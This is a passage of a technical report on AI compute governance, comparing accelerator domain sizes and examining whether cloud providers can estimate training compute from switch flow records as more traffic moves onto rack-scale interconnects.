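AWS and AMD also build domains of roughly one rack's capacity. AWS's Trn3 UltraServer joins up to 144 Trainium3 chips and has an advertised rate of about 0.36 exaflops (0.36 × 10^18 operations per second) in FP8, the same as the GB200 rack. VentureBeat reports that AMD's Helios delivers about 2.9 exaflops in FP4 and has 31 TB of memory. Tom's Hardware lists 0.04 exaflops in FP4 and 432 GB of memory for each of AMD's MI455X GPUs, so both Helios totals correspond to 72 GPUs.

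Huawei compensates for slower chips by joining more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, which Huawei also calls the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, has 384 chips and is commonly quoted at about 0.3 exaflops in BF16. Huawei said in 2025 that it had scaled up deployment of this system. TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* reports that the successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, has up to 8,192 chips and 8 exaflops in FP8, and fills about 160 cabinets. That is just under 10^15 FP8 operations per second per chip, which agrees fairly well with the rating of about 10^15 that Lockwood, who publishes reference notes on accelerators, gives for the best version of the chip.

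It is less clear which configuration customers will get. Huawei lists the Atlas 950 with 64 or 1,024 chips and a maximum of 1 exaflop, an eighth of the full system. At the launch, Huawei planned to release the Atlas 950 in the last quarter of 2026 and the Atlas 960 a year later, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei unveils new offering for AI infra at Shanghai event*. The Atlas 960 would have up to 15,488 chips and 30 exaflops, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*. The 30-exaflop figure is presumably also for FP8.

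Google has the largest domain already in service. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* describes a pod of 9,216 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own accelerators. Each chip performs 2,307 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 4,614 trillion in FP8, so the pod reaches 42.5 exaflops in FP8. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, the pod would perform 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in FP8 or 6.6 × 10^25 in BF16. At that utilisation, it could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks of BF16 training and the American states' threshold of 10^26 in 68 days of FP8 training.

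A tenant might rent only a slice of the pod, which is a portion that a customer can use as one unit. The largest slice in Google Cloud's table of common slices has 2,048 chips, and it would still produce 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in BF16 over 90 days. The same job would need far more than one GB200 rack, so its traffic would cross a switch that the provider monitors.

The next generation is slightly larger. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a domain of 9,600 TPU 8t training chips. Each chip performs 12.6 × 10^15 FP4 operations per second, for a total of 121 exaflops. The paper says that FP4 doubles the throughput of the chip's matrix unit, so the FP8 total is probably around 60 exaflops. Google announced the chip in April 2026 and planned to make it generally available later that year.

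All results below assume 90 days at 40% utilisation. Makers publish ratings for different formats, so results in FP4 aren't directly comparable with those in FP8 or BF16.

| Domain | Accelerators | Status | Peak rate, exaflops | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | 72 | Shipping | 0.36 (FP8) | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| AWS Trn3 UltraServer | 144 | Shipping | 0.36 (FP8) | 1.1 × 10^24 |
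| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | Shipping | 0.30 (BF16) | 9 × 10^23 |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Shipping | 1.26 (FP8) | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| AMD Helios | 72 | Announced | 2.9 (FP4) | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Huawei Atlas 950, listed version | 1,024 | Announced for late 2026 | 1 (FP8) | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| Huawei Atlas 950, full version | 8,192 | Announced for late 2026 | 8 (FP8) | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 | 15,488 | Announced for late 2027 | 30 (probably FP8) | 9.3 × 10^25 |
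| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | Shipping | 42.5 (FP8) | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Google TPU 8t superpod | 9,600 | Announced for 2026 | 121 (FP4) | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| NVIDIA Rubin Ultra NVL144 | 144 | Announced, reportedly delayed to 2028 | 2.5 (FP8, estimate) | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| NVIDIA Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 576 | Announced | 10 (FP8, estimate) | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| NVIDIA Feynman NVL1152 | 1,152 | Announced | No rating published | At least 6 × 10^25 if each GPU matches Rubin |

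### How firm NVIDIA's plans are

The last three rows are the least certain. NVIDIA plans to double the number of GPUs in a rack to 144, to combine eight 72-GPU racks into a domain of 576, and later to do the same with eight 144-GPU racks. It has built a working 576-GPU prototype, called Polyphe, from GB200 hardware.

NVIDIA has changed what "NVL576" refers to, which can mislead anyone looking up specifications. In 2025 it meant one rack of 144 GPU packages with four compute chips each, as heise online's *Kyber Rack* explains, and DatacenterDynamics gave the rack's training rate as 5 exaflops in FP8. The current NVL576 has 576 packages in eight racks. NVIDIA has since halved the number of compute chips in each package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). The estimates in the table therefore assume that each package performs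 about as well as one of today's Rubin GPUs. For the 144-GPU rack, this gives half the 2025 rating.

In that article, SemiAnalysis reports a delay of more than a year to the 144-GPU rack, which it attributes to problems manufacturing the large circuit board that joins the rack's trays. NVIDIA responded only that its roadmap was intact. If SemiAnalysis is right, NVIDIA's largest widely available domain in 2027 will still have 72 GPUs. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands*, also expected the 576-GPU system to ship only in low volume for testing, and described the 1,152-GPU system as years away.

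NVIDIA's past announcements give some reason to doubt announced domain sizes. When NVIDIA introduced the GB200 NVL72, it said fifth-generation NVLink could connect up to 576 GPUs, but the largest domain it now lists for that generation is 72 GPUs.

### Who can see inside a TPU pod

Unlike an NVL72 rack, an Ironwood pod connects each chip directly to its nearest neighbours in three dimensions, through links that Google calls the inter-chip interconnect (ICI). Groups of 64 chips form cubes, and optical circuit switches join the cubes into a pod, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*. These switches redirect light without reading packets, so they can't produce flow records as an Ethernet switch can.

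The gap between the two networks is also wider. Each Ironwood chip has 1,200 GB/s of ICI bandwidth, counting both directions, and 100 gigabits per second to the data-center network. Assuming the second figure counts one direction, as is usual for network cards, the ratio is 600 GB/s to 12.5 GB/s each way, or 48 to 1. A monitoring system that covered only the data-center network could miss all the accelerator traffic of a run above 10^26 FLOP.

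Google, however, designs and operates the ICI, so it can build whatever measurements it wants into its chips. The provider of an NVL72 rack depends on NVIDIA for the hardware and software that measure NVLink traffic. Google already has to monitor the condition of the links inside the domain to keep a pod running. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* describes real-time telemetry across tens of thousands of chips. The system detects faulty ICI links and routes traffic around them without stopping the job, and optical switches reconfigure the hardware after failures.

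That doesn't establish that Google counts the bytes each tenant sends over them, or keeps the counts. But Google may not need ICI byte counts to estimate a run's compute. Its systems have to set the optical switches to create a slice from several cubes, so Google can tell which chips belong to the slice and for how long. Google Cloud also offers customers who reserve capacity in a particular mode a full view of the topology, utilisation and health of their TPUs, which suggests that Google can collect the same information. Multiplying the number of chips by duration and utilisation gives a rough total. It would be very rough if "utilisation" only meant the share of time a chip was occupied, because an occupied chip may be working far below its peak.

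Google's access to telemetry may also vary between customers. Vahdat says that the eighth-generation TPU will offer bare-metal access, which lets customers use the hardware without Google's virtualization software in between. The SemiAnalysis glossary calls Ironwood the first TPU that Google sells for other companies to run their own inference on. If some of those chips are in buildings that Google doesn't operate, it may have no access to their telemetry.

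Google is both the developer and the provider for its own models, such as Gemini. It can see everything that happens in the pod, but a regulator who wants a second, independent source for the amount of training compute can't get one from the provider.

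## Measurements of traffic in real training and inference jobs

Calculations like those of Wang and colleagues derive traffic from a model's size and layout, so they can be wrong if real software behaves differently. The best check comes from training runs on eight-GPU servers, where measured traffic closely matched a formula and almost all of it stayed inside the servers. For 72-GPU NVL72 racks, published training studies report how fast a job ran and which network each kind of traffic used, but not how many bytes each network carried.

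### Dense models on eight-GPU servers

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, trained GPT-style models of 39 to 145 billion parameters on servers with eight NVIDIA Hopper GPUs each. The traffic they measured in one training step closely matched a formula based on the model's dimensions and layout. Tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99% of the bytes, and its groups had at most eight GPUs, so less than 1% of the traffic could have crossed between servers.

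These jobs were small, however. Most had only two replicas, and the layout that Li and colleagues list for the 145-billion-parameter model has one, so its GPUs have no gradients to exchange. They argue that the result holds at larger scales because GPU memory limits how many gradients each GPU can hold. But a developer who adds replicas usually gives each one a smaller share of the batch. Each GPU then processes fewer tokens, which reduces its tensor-parallel traffic but not its gradient traffic.

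In Meta's main layout for training Llama 3 405B, each GPU handled about eight layers and its replica processed 131,072 tokens per step. With four all-reduces per layer among eight GPUs, each GPU sent about 237 GB of tensor-parallel traffic over NVLink per step. The 325 TB of gradient and pipeline traffic that left the servers comes to about 20 GB per GPU. Tensor parallelism therefore made up about 92% of the total, and the scale-out network carried about 8%, several times the share in Li and colleagues' tests.

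In *UB-Mesh*, a Huawei paper, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025) broke down the traffic of a much larger model, an in-house mixture-of-experts model with two trillion parameters. They used the result to argue for a network with most of its bandwidth over short distances.

| Kind of parallelism | Size of one transfer | Transfers | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 360 MB | 4,992 | 1,755 GB | 52.9% |
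| Sequence | 180 MB / 360 MB | 4,992 / 1,664 | 1,462.5 GB | 44.1% |
| Expert | 10.5 MB | 4,992 | 51.2 GB | 1.5% |
| Data | 711.75 MB | 64 | 44.5 GB | 1.3% |
| Pipeline | 192 MB | 26 | 4.9 GB | 0.1% |

The paper lists 1,775 GB for tensor parallelism, but multiplying the transfer size by the count gives 1,755 GB, which also fits the stated share. Sequence parallelism here is what Meta calls context parallelism. Unlike Li and colleagues' measurements, these totals can't be used to confirm other calculations, because each was itself calculated by multiplying a transfer size by a number of transfers.

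The breakdown does show how much the traffic on the scale-out network can depend on the size of the domain. Suppose that tensor-parallel groups fill eight-chip servers and sequence-parallel groups extend across several servers. The scale-out network could then carry 1,563 GB, which is everything except the tensor-parallel traffic. A 64-chip domain that held both kinds of group would leave about 100 GB on that network, or 94% less. The provider would still see the gradient and pipeline transfers and could use them to time the training steps.

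| Job | Basis | Tensor-parallel share of bytes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-style models, 146 billion to 1 trillion parameters (Wang and colleagues) | Calculated | Over 75% |
| GPT-style models, 39 to 145 billion parameters (Li and colleagues) | Measured | Over 99% |
| Huawei's two-trillion-parameter model (Liao and colleagues) | Calculated | 53%, or 97% with sequence parallelism |
| Llama 3 405B | Calculated from Meta's layout | About 92% |

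All four rows support the claim that most bytes stay on the short-range network. Most of the loss of visibility had already happened with eight-GPU servers, before rack-scale interconnects, because a tensor-parallel group of eight GPUs fits in one server.

### How regular the traffic is

Li and colleagues could predict a dense model's traffic without running the job, because the layout determines which GPUs communicate and the model's dimensions determine how much data they exchange. They trained the 39-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs in two layouts, each with four replicas. In the first, two tensor-parallel groups of four GPUs shared each server. In the second, one group of eight filled each server, so more of the gradient traffic had to travel between servers. A provider would therefore have seen different traffic from the same model on the same number of GPUs.

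The timing was also regular. Li and colleagues recorded the traffic one GPU sent during a step of the 145-billion-parameter run and found that the GPU alternated between sending data and sending nothing. Developers split a replica's share of the batch into micro-batches, which pass through the pipeline one after another. With *m* micro-batches, the GPU went through 2*m* similar blocks of communication, *m* for the forward passes and *m* for the backward passes. Each block contained many tensor-parallel transfers and one pipeline transfer.

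That recording included NVLink traffic, so it doesn't directly measure what a provider would see. Without the tensor-parallel transfers, the scale-out network should still carry one pipeline transfer per block, plus a burst of gradients at the end of the step if there is more than one replica. This pattern is probably just as regular, because the same schedule controls it.

Gradient and pipeline transfers may be hard to detect with infrequent port-counter readings, because they took only about 1% of the step time in these tests.

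Even a well-instrumented cluster may not record the training steps. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses 55 days of monitoring data from a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs in eight-GPU servers. The cluster was used to train Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Tensor-parallel traffic used NVLink, gradients used InfiniBand, and storage had its own Ethernet network. The operators had 751 metrics but no measurement of speed per training step, so they noticed slow machines only by comparing whole sessions. A provider may be able to extract much more information from a network than it routinely collects.

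Mixture-of-experts traffic is less predictable because the router chooses experts while the job runs. Li and colleagues found some patterns in it when they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Each expert layer exchanges tokens four times per batch. The second exchange reverses the first, because the results must return to the GPUs that sent the tokens, and the two exchanges in the backward pass repeat this pattern. Over the first 500 steps, the traffic also became more even across pairs of GPUs as the router learned to balance the load.

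### Expert exchange on eight-GPU servers

Tensor parallelism doesn't dominate every large job, because some developers of mixture-of-experts models don't use it. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes training software from the Allen Institute for AI that splits models only by expert and by layer. It omits tensor parallelism because each expert already fits on one GPU and tensor parallelism would compete with the expert exchange for NVLink bandwidth. The software ran on up to 512 B300 GPUs in eight-GPU servers, with one 800-gigabit InfiniBand connection per GPU.

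Their larger models used expert-parallel groups of exactly eight, so that each group filled a server. A group of 16 would halve the expert weights that each GPU has to store, but tokens would then have to cross InfiniBand in every expert layer. Tao and colleagues tested groups of 16 and 32 in short benchmarks and kept groups of eight for their main training configurations. A provider watching InfiniBand would therefore see gradients once per step and pipeline transfers for every micro-batch, but no expert exchange. Eight-GPU servers were enough to hide it. (Tao and colleagues worked out these paths from the cluster's configuration and did not count bytes.)

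The larger domain could also hide the gradient traffic in their largest main configuration, a model of 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 GPUs. It had eight pipeline stages of 64 GPUs each, with eight copies of every expert. The software numbers the GPUs in each stage consecutively. If the same job ran on eight NVL72 racks, using 64 GPUs in each, every rack would hold one complete stage and all the copies of its parameters. The gradient traffic between domains would fall from about 34 TB per step, at two bytes per gradient, to zero.

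Even if the provider saw no gradient traffic, it would still see every pipeline transfer, since neighbouring stages would be in different racks. All 512 GPUs would take part in these transfers, so the provider could count them, and pauses as the pipeline emptied would probably reveal where each step ended.

DeepSeek also used eight-GPU servers to train DeepSeek-V3, but it spread each set of experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so tokens had to cross the scale-out network. Each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer. If the router chose them at random, they would be spread over 5.3 servers on average, but DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers.

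DeepSeek limited how many servers each token's experts could span to save bandwidth on the slower network between servers. The software sends one copy of the token to each of those servers over InfiniBand, then passes it to the right GPUs over NVLink. Traffic between servers therefore depends on how many servers a token reaches, not how many experts it uses, and the limit removes about a quarter of the copies. In an NVL72 rack, all 64 GPUs could share one NVLink domain, and the limit would no longer save any scale-out traffic.

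### Expert exchange inside an NVL72 rack

Benchmarks of DeepSeek-V3 give a rough idea of how much traffic moves onto NVLink. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 1,412 tokens per second per GPU on 1,024 H100 GPUs and 4,020 on 256 GB200 GPUs, both using eight-bit formats. DeepSeek-V3 represents a token as 7,168 numbers and has 58 expert layers. With four exchanges per layer, four copies per exchange and two bytes per number, each token generates:

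58 × 4 × 4 × 7,168 × 2 bytes ≈ 13.3 MB

At the H100 speed, this comes to about 19 GB/s per GPU, well within the capacity of a 50 GB/s network card. At the GB200 speed, it would be 53 GB/s, enough to fill the GB200's card and leave no room for gradients. Actual network traffic would be lower because some copies go to the token's own server, and lower still if the software sent some of the data in eight-bit form. The estimate still shows why developers want this exchange on NVLink and how much traffic the provider would then no longer see.

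*Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from production training at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, on 512 GB300 GPUs in several NVL72 racks. Each expert-parallel group had 32 GPUs, so it could fit in one rack, whereas with eight-GPU servers it would have spanned four servers. New software for the expert layers raised throughput from 761 to 1,070 tokens per second per GPU.

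The racks still had to exchange parameters because Cursor used fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU collects parameters stored on others. Sul and colleagues give this collection as an example of traffic between racks. Tao and colleagues explain that some configurations repeat it for every layer and every micro-batch. The scale-out network could therefore be busier than with one gradient exchange per step. The faster software would also have made this traffic more frequent. If the number of tokens per step stayed the same, each step took 29% less time and the visible bytes per second rose by 41%, even though the software sped up work inside the racks.

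Expert exchange can leave the rack even on NVL72 hardware. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's developers found their software could assign an expert-parallel group to GPUs in different racks without warning, which sent the exchange over InfiniBand. They changed the software to keep each group in one rack, and end-to-end throughput rose by 20%. The same job on the same hardware would have looked quite different to a provider before and after the fix.

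These cases don't establish what fraction of a mixture-of-experts job's traffic is expert exchange. Wang and colleagues calculated 27% for a small model, while Liao and colleagues' figure for Huawei's model is 1.5%. Huawei's figure is lower partly because tensor and sequence parallelism generate so much traffic in its layout. Expert exchange could be most of the traffic in a job that uses neither, like those of Tao and colleagues.

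### Inference can be quiet too

A busy rack with a quiet scale-out network could be serving users just as easily as running a small training job, so a provider might mistake inference for training. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, a benchmark dated May 2026, compares the two systems on a model with 256 experts per layer.

 In both systems, separate groups of GPUs read the prompts and generated the answers.

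The rack generated answers with 32-way expert parallelism in its fastest mid-range configurations, while the B200 servers used 8-way groups. At 125 tokens per second per user, the rack produced 4,130 tokens per second per GPU and the B200 servers produced 941, a ratio of 4.4. The gap was much smaller at other speeds. At 25 tokens per second per user, where the service handles many slow conversations at once, the ratio was 1.15. SemiAnalysis attributes the peak ratio to expert exchange over NVLink. A 32-way group on B200 servers would have had to use a network with one-eighteenth of NVLink's bandwidth per GPU.

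This comparison measures speed, not how much traffic moved off the scale-out network. An 8-way group fits in one B200 server, so expert exchange stayed on NVLink in both systems. The B200 servers did have to pass data between the GPUs that read prompts and those that generated answers. DeepSeek R1 stores about 70 KB of intermediate results per token at 16-bit precision. In one 44-GPU configuration, that implies roughly 4 GB/s for the whole group, less than a tenth of what one network card can carry. One of the 32-way configurations on the rack also used 44 GPUs, few enough for this transfer to stay on NVLink as well.

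Engineers plan for even wider groups. *LatentMoE* (2026) models a service on GB200 GPUs with experts spread over 64 of them, chosen so that the exchange stays inside one NVLink domain. If the exchanges crossed the scale-out network between servers, a provider might be able to tell training from inference, because training needs four exchanges per expert layer and inference needs only two. When the group fits inside a rack, these exchanges don't cross that network.

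For a job that fits in one rack, storage traffic is a better clue that it is training. In Lablup's cluster, 406 bursts of checkpoint writing averaged about 40 GB/s, and loading a checkpoint after a restart averaged about 150 GB/s. An inference service also loads a model when it starts, but it doesn't need to keep writing new versions of the parameters. These rates come from a job on about 60 servers, and the bursts from a single rack could be much smaller.

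### The missing byte counts

Testing the calculated shares for a 72-GPU domain would require counting the bytes on both networks during the same job. One suitable tool is NCCL Inspector, an add-on to NCCL, the NVIDIA library that handles most communication between NVIDIA GPUs. It logs each operation's type, message size and number of GPUs. NVIDIA's *Real-Time Performance Monitoring and Faster Debugging with NCCL Inspector and Prometheus* shows separate dashboards for operations that stay on NVLink and those that also use the scale-out network. One sample record from an NVL72 system lists 64 participants on a single node. A compute tray has only four GPUs, so the tool apparently treats the NVLink domain as one node, which is the division the test would need.

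The tool runs inside the tenant's job, and the tenant has to turn it on. NVIDIA demonstrated it on a large pre-training job by restricting the network, which cut computing speed from about 310 to 268 trillion operations per second per GPU. The published results include bandwidth and speed but not total traffic for the two networks.

Laboratory tests on NVL72 racks don't replace measurements from real jobs. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) includes tests on a GB200 rack, but they cover individual operations and layers rather than a whole job, and they distribute tokens perfectly evenly among the experts. Outsiders also often can't calculate a real job's traffic because, as Avesani and colleagues point out, technical reports on leading models frequently omit the parallel layout, the placement of accelerators and the type of interconnect.

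The lack of measurements matters most for the gradient calculations, because their formula assumes an efficient hierarchical all-reduce. No published byte count confirms that real jobs on NVL72 racks use one.

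## A deployed system that reconstructs training jobs from switch records

At least one provider already reconstructs training jobs without seeing the traffic inside its servers. Jiang and colleagues, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, built LLMPrism, which has been running on a large production platform since October 2024. Its only input is flow records from network switches, so it never receives the tensor-parallel traffic inside a machine. In Li and colleagues' tests on eight-GPU servers, that traffic made up more than 99% of all bytes. If tenants on the platform split their models in a similar way, LLMPrism reconstructs their jobs from records of less than 1% of the bytes.

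### From flow records to a timeline

LLMPrism first identifies which accelerators belong to the same job. It groups any two that exchange flows, then keeps adding accelerators that exchange flows with any member of the group until none are left to add.

One job usually produces several of these groups. Suppose a job runs on 64 eight-GPU servers, with eight replicas, eight pipeline stages per replica and one tensor-parallel group in each server. The GPU in position 1 of each server holds one slice of that server's stage. It sends activations to the position 1 GPU that holds the matching slice of the next stage, and combines gradients with the position 1 GPUs that hold the same slice in other replicas. The GPUs in position 2 form another group, and so on up to position 8. Only tensor-parallel traffic connects one position to another, and that traffic never reaches a switch, so the flow records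 contain eight separate groups of 64 GPUs.

LLMPrism repairs the split using the physical location of each accelerator, which every provider knows. It merges groups that occupy the same servers. All eight groups in the example occupy the same 64 servers, so LLMPrism merges them into one job of 512 GPUs.

LLMPrism next finds where each training step begins and ends. Replicas exchange gradients once per step, so flows come in clusters, and LLMPrism uses the gaps between clusters to place the boundaries.

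Within each step, the system distinguishes pipeline from data parallelism by how much flow sizes vary. Pipeline transfers are all about the same size because activations normally have the same dimensions in every micro-batch. Gradient transfers vary more because training software usually sends gradients in bundles that contain different numbers of parameters. A refinement step then corrects some of the labels. Many errors are easy to find because the labels must be consistent with each other. For example, if GPUs A and B hold copies of the same parameters, and so do B and C, then A and C must too.

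LLMPrism uses the boundaries and labels to assemble a timeline of the job's steps and the communication within them. The provider can then look for unusually long steps and try to trace the cause.

### Accuracy in production

LLMPrism found 19 jobs among 2,880 GPUs using one minute of flow records. If those jobs used all the GPUs, they averaged about 150 each.

Jiang and colleagues tested the labelling on five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, and LLMPrism identified the type of communication correctly in every case. Without the refinement step, accuracy on one minute of records was 96.00%, so the flow sizes already contained most of the information. The reconstructed timelines were within 0.3% of the real ones. A training step for Llama 3 405B would have taken roughly six seconds, and 0.3% of that is 18 milliseconds.

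LLMPrism recognised jobs, labelled their communication and timed their steps without the tensor-parallel traffic. This is strong evidence that a provider can recover most of a job's structure without observing most of the bytes it sends, at least on ordinary servers.

The evidence comes from five jobs of the same size, though, so it can't establish how often the labelling fails on unusual jobs. The five belonged to internal tenants, who may be more likely than outside customers to use standard software and layouts. Some of the researchers work for the provider whose system they evaluated, and no outside group has published a replication. The paper is seven pages long and appeared in a conference's supplemental volume.

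### What other operators do with network measurements

Alibaba Cloud has a system that infers similar information from a cruder signal. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on a cloud with more than 40,000 GPUs, where about 2,000 training jobs run at once. The system finds network faults by sending small test messages, or pings, between network cards. Testing every pair of cards is too slow, since one round with 2,048 cards took 34 minutes and a typical training step lasts about 30 seconds. Alibaba's engineers wanted to test only the pairs that a job was using, but tenants don't tell Alibaba how they have split their models across GPUs.

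SkeletonHunter has one advantage over LLMPrism. Tenants run their jobs in containers, isolated software environments that the platform creates for them, so the provider already knows which containers belong to which job. SkeletonHunter only has to infer the layout, which it does from each network card's throughput, averaged over each second, with no record of where the data went.

These readings are enough because the traffic is strongly periodic. A card is nearly idle for most of a step and then sends a burst when the replicas exchange gradients. In one container, the one-second averages peaked at about 15 gigabits per second, although the true peaks were close to the full speed of the link. The software converts each card's readings into a frequency spectrum and clusters cards with similar spectra. GPUs in the same position in different replicas do the same work at the same time, so they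 fall into the same cluster, and the size of a cluster gives the number of replicas. Dividing the number of GPUs by the number of replicas gives the size of one replica. The software then uses small delays between bursts to distinguish the pipeline stages.

In an example from Liu and colleagues with the same layout as the 512-GPU job above, each GPU's network card connects to only nine others: seven counterparts in other replicas and two cards in neighbouring pipeline stages. SkeletonHunter pings only pairs like these, which cut a round of tests on 2,048 cards from 34 minutes to 25 seconds.

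Over six months, SkeletonHunter found 4,816 network failures. Its precision (the share of alarms that were real) was 98.2%, and its recall (the share of real failures it caught) was 99.3%, which the team estimated from users' complaints. The evaluation doesn't separately report the accuracy of the inferred layouts, and a slightly wrong layout could still lead to the right fault, so SkeletonHunter is weaker evidence than LLMPrism on the accuracy of reconstruction. But it covered more than two million jobs that users had submitted to a commercial cloud, so the rhythm it depends on can't be limited to a few internal projects.

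SkeletonHunter also requires more access to the tenant's machines than LLMPrism, which needs nothing outside the switches. SkeletonHunter's monitoring program runs next to the training program and shares its network environment. A provider that rents out whole machines with none of its own software on them might be unable to run such a program.

A provider seems to need at least flow records or frequent readings for each card. *SAKURAONE* (2026) shows the limits of coarser data in a study of a cluster that a single organisation used to develop language models. The switch counters gave totals for a whole section of the cluster, so the operators couldn't attribute bytes to individual jobs. The readings for one large job included traffic from a six-machine job in the same section. The counters were also read only once a minute, which smoothed out the bursts that mark training steps.

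Newer switches can measure traffic in much finer detail. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes Ethernet switches that record a histogram of bandwidth for every microsecond. In a healthy all-reduce or similar operation, a card either sends at full speed or waits. If one machine is slow, its bandwidth fluctuates while the other machines alternate between full speed and idle. Operators can use this difference to find the slow machine even if the fault is outside the network. The method doesn't reconstruct jobs, but such switches could register bursts far too short for one-second readings to capture.

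### Grouping and merging on NVL72 racks

Neither LLMPrism nor SkeletonHunter has a published test on a rack-scale domain, so how well they would work there must be inferred from the individual steps of the method. The merging step is the most obvious problem.

In an NVL72 rack, each four-GPU compute tray is a separate machine. Suppose the 512-GPU job runs on eight racks, with 64 GPUs and one complete replica in each. All pipeline transfers would stay on NVLink, and on the scale-out network each GPU would exchange gradients only with its counterparts in the other seven racks. Grouping GPUs by their flows would produce 64 groups of eight, compared with eight groups of 64 on the older servers.

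LLMPrism's rule of merging groups that occupy the same machines would help only a little. Four GPUs share a tray, so four groups would occupy the same eight trays. The rule would combine each such set of four and report 16 jobs of 32 GPUs each. This is a serious error for a regulator interested in total compute, because each apparent job would have one sixteenth of the real job's computation.

The natural fix is to merge groups that occupy the same NVLink domains. All 64 groups occupy the same eight racks, so merging would make them one job again. To do this, the provider needs a map of which trays belong to which rack, and ordinary software identifiers may not contain this information. In the training software that NVIDIA used for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, for example, each machine had a random identifier unrelated to its position. But the provider installed the racks, so it should have the map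 or be able to get one from the NVLink domains' identifiers.

Even with the map, requiring identical sets of racks would fail on some jobs. In the arrangement of Llama 3 405B where each 128-GPU replica spans two racks, one rack holds pipeline stages 1 to 8 and the other holds stages 9 to 16. With a simple pipeline schedule, the two racks exchange data only between stages 8 and 9. Groups for stages 1 to 7 would occupy only the first rack of each pair, groups for stages 10 to 16 only the second, and groups that contain stages 8 and 9 both. The provider would count this one job as three, two with 7,168 GPUs and one with 2,048.

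| Job and arrangement | Groups from flows alone | Jobs after merging by identical machines | Jobs after merging by identical racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 GPUs on eight-GPU servers | 8 | 1 | Not applicable |
| 512 GPUs on NVL72, one replica per rack | 64 | 16 | 1 |
| 512 GPUs on NVL72, one pipeline stage per rack | 64 | 16 | 1 |
| Llama 3 405B on NVL72, two racks per replica | 120 | 30 | 3 |

A looser rule would merge any groups that have a rack in common. It would merge the Llama 3 405B groups into one job, since the groups with stages 8 and 9 overlap with all the others. It would also merge separate jobs much more often, because any two jobs that shared a rack would become one.

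The stricter rule can also merge separate jobs. If two 256-GPU jobs each used 32 GPUs in every one of the eight racks, they would occupy the same domains, and the provider would record one 512-GPU job. A similar error could occur on older servers if two jobs each used four GPUs in every server, but a domain with nine times as many GPUs has more room for several jobs. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) describes running training and inference from different tenants in one domain as a way to improve utilisation and cost.

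Rental records would prevent some of these mistakes, because the provider knows which trays each tenant rents and can refuse to merge across tenants. Within one tenant's machines, timing would be a better guide. All parts of a synchronous job finish their steps together, so their gradient bursts should coincide for hours. Two unrelated jobs would rarely stay in sync, and even two copies of the same experiment would probably drift out of step. SkeletonHunter already compares the bursts of different network cards. A provider that combined this comparison with rack maps could probably recover most multi-rack jobs, though nobody has published a test.

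SkeletonHunter's clustering would also need some adjustment. It assumes that two network cards in the same server never hold the same position in different replicas, because a server's GPUs normally belong to one replica. That would often remain true of a four-GPU tray, but it would be false for a whole rack in the Nebius example of Nemotron-4 340B, where all four replicas of a pipeline stage share a rack. Simply replacing "server" with "rack" in the software would therefore produce wrong results.

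A network card's address also doesn't always identify the GPU whose data it carries. Liu and colleagues explain that when a GPU sends data to a GPU in a different position on another server, the software first moves the data over NVLink to the GPU in the matching position on its own server, which sends it out through its own card. In a rack, the software could in principle pass the data to any of the other 71 GPUs first. The flow records would still show the right racks but might connect the wrong GPUs within them.

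### Finding steps and reading the layout

Step boundaries should remain visible in switch records for most jobs after the move to larger domains, because racks that hold different replicas still exchange gradients at every step. Gradient exchange is usually the largest component of the traffic that reaches the network. *MonkeyTree* (2026) puts it at 7.5 times the pipeline traffic for a Llama model and 29.4 times for a GPT model.

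The bursts become shorter, by a factor of about ten for the 8-billion-parameter model on 576 GPUs. A flow record has a start time and a duration, so it would still show the burst. In one-second averages, the same burst could be hard to distinguish from background traffic, so shorter bursts would probably degrade SkeletonHunter's results more than LLMPrism's.

In some jobs, moving traffic onto a rack-scale interconnect would hide a great many bytes from the provider but might make the job easier to read, because the gaps between bursts could become clearer. DeepSeek-V3's token exchanges crossed the scale-out network throughout each step. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* describes software that overlaps 93% of this exchange with computation, which speeds up training but also fills the quiet periods an observer could use to find the steps. If the experts share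 an NVL72 rack, their exchange leaves the monitored network and the remaining bursts stand out more. On older servers, a test based on the variety of flow sizes could also misclassify token exchanges as gradients, because their sizes vary with the router's choices.

With fully sharded data parallelism, GPUs may collect parameters from other racks during most of the step, so there could be few long gaps in traffic between racks. A provider might then have to look for a repeating pattern, as SkeletonHunter does.

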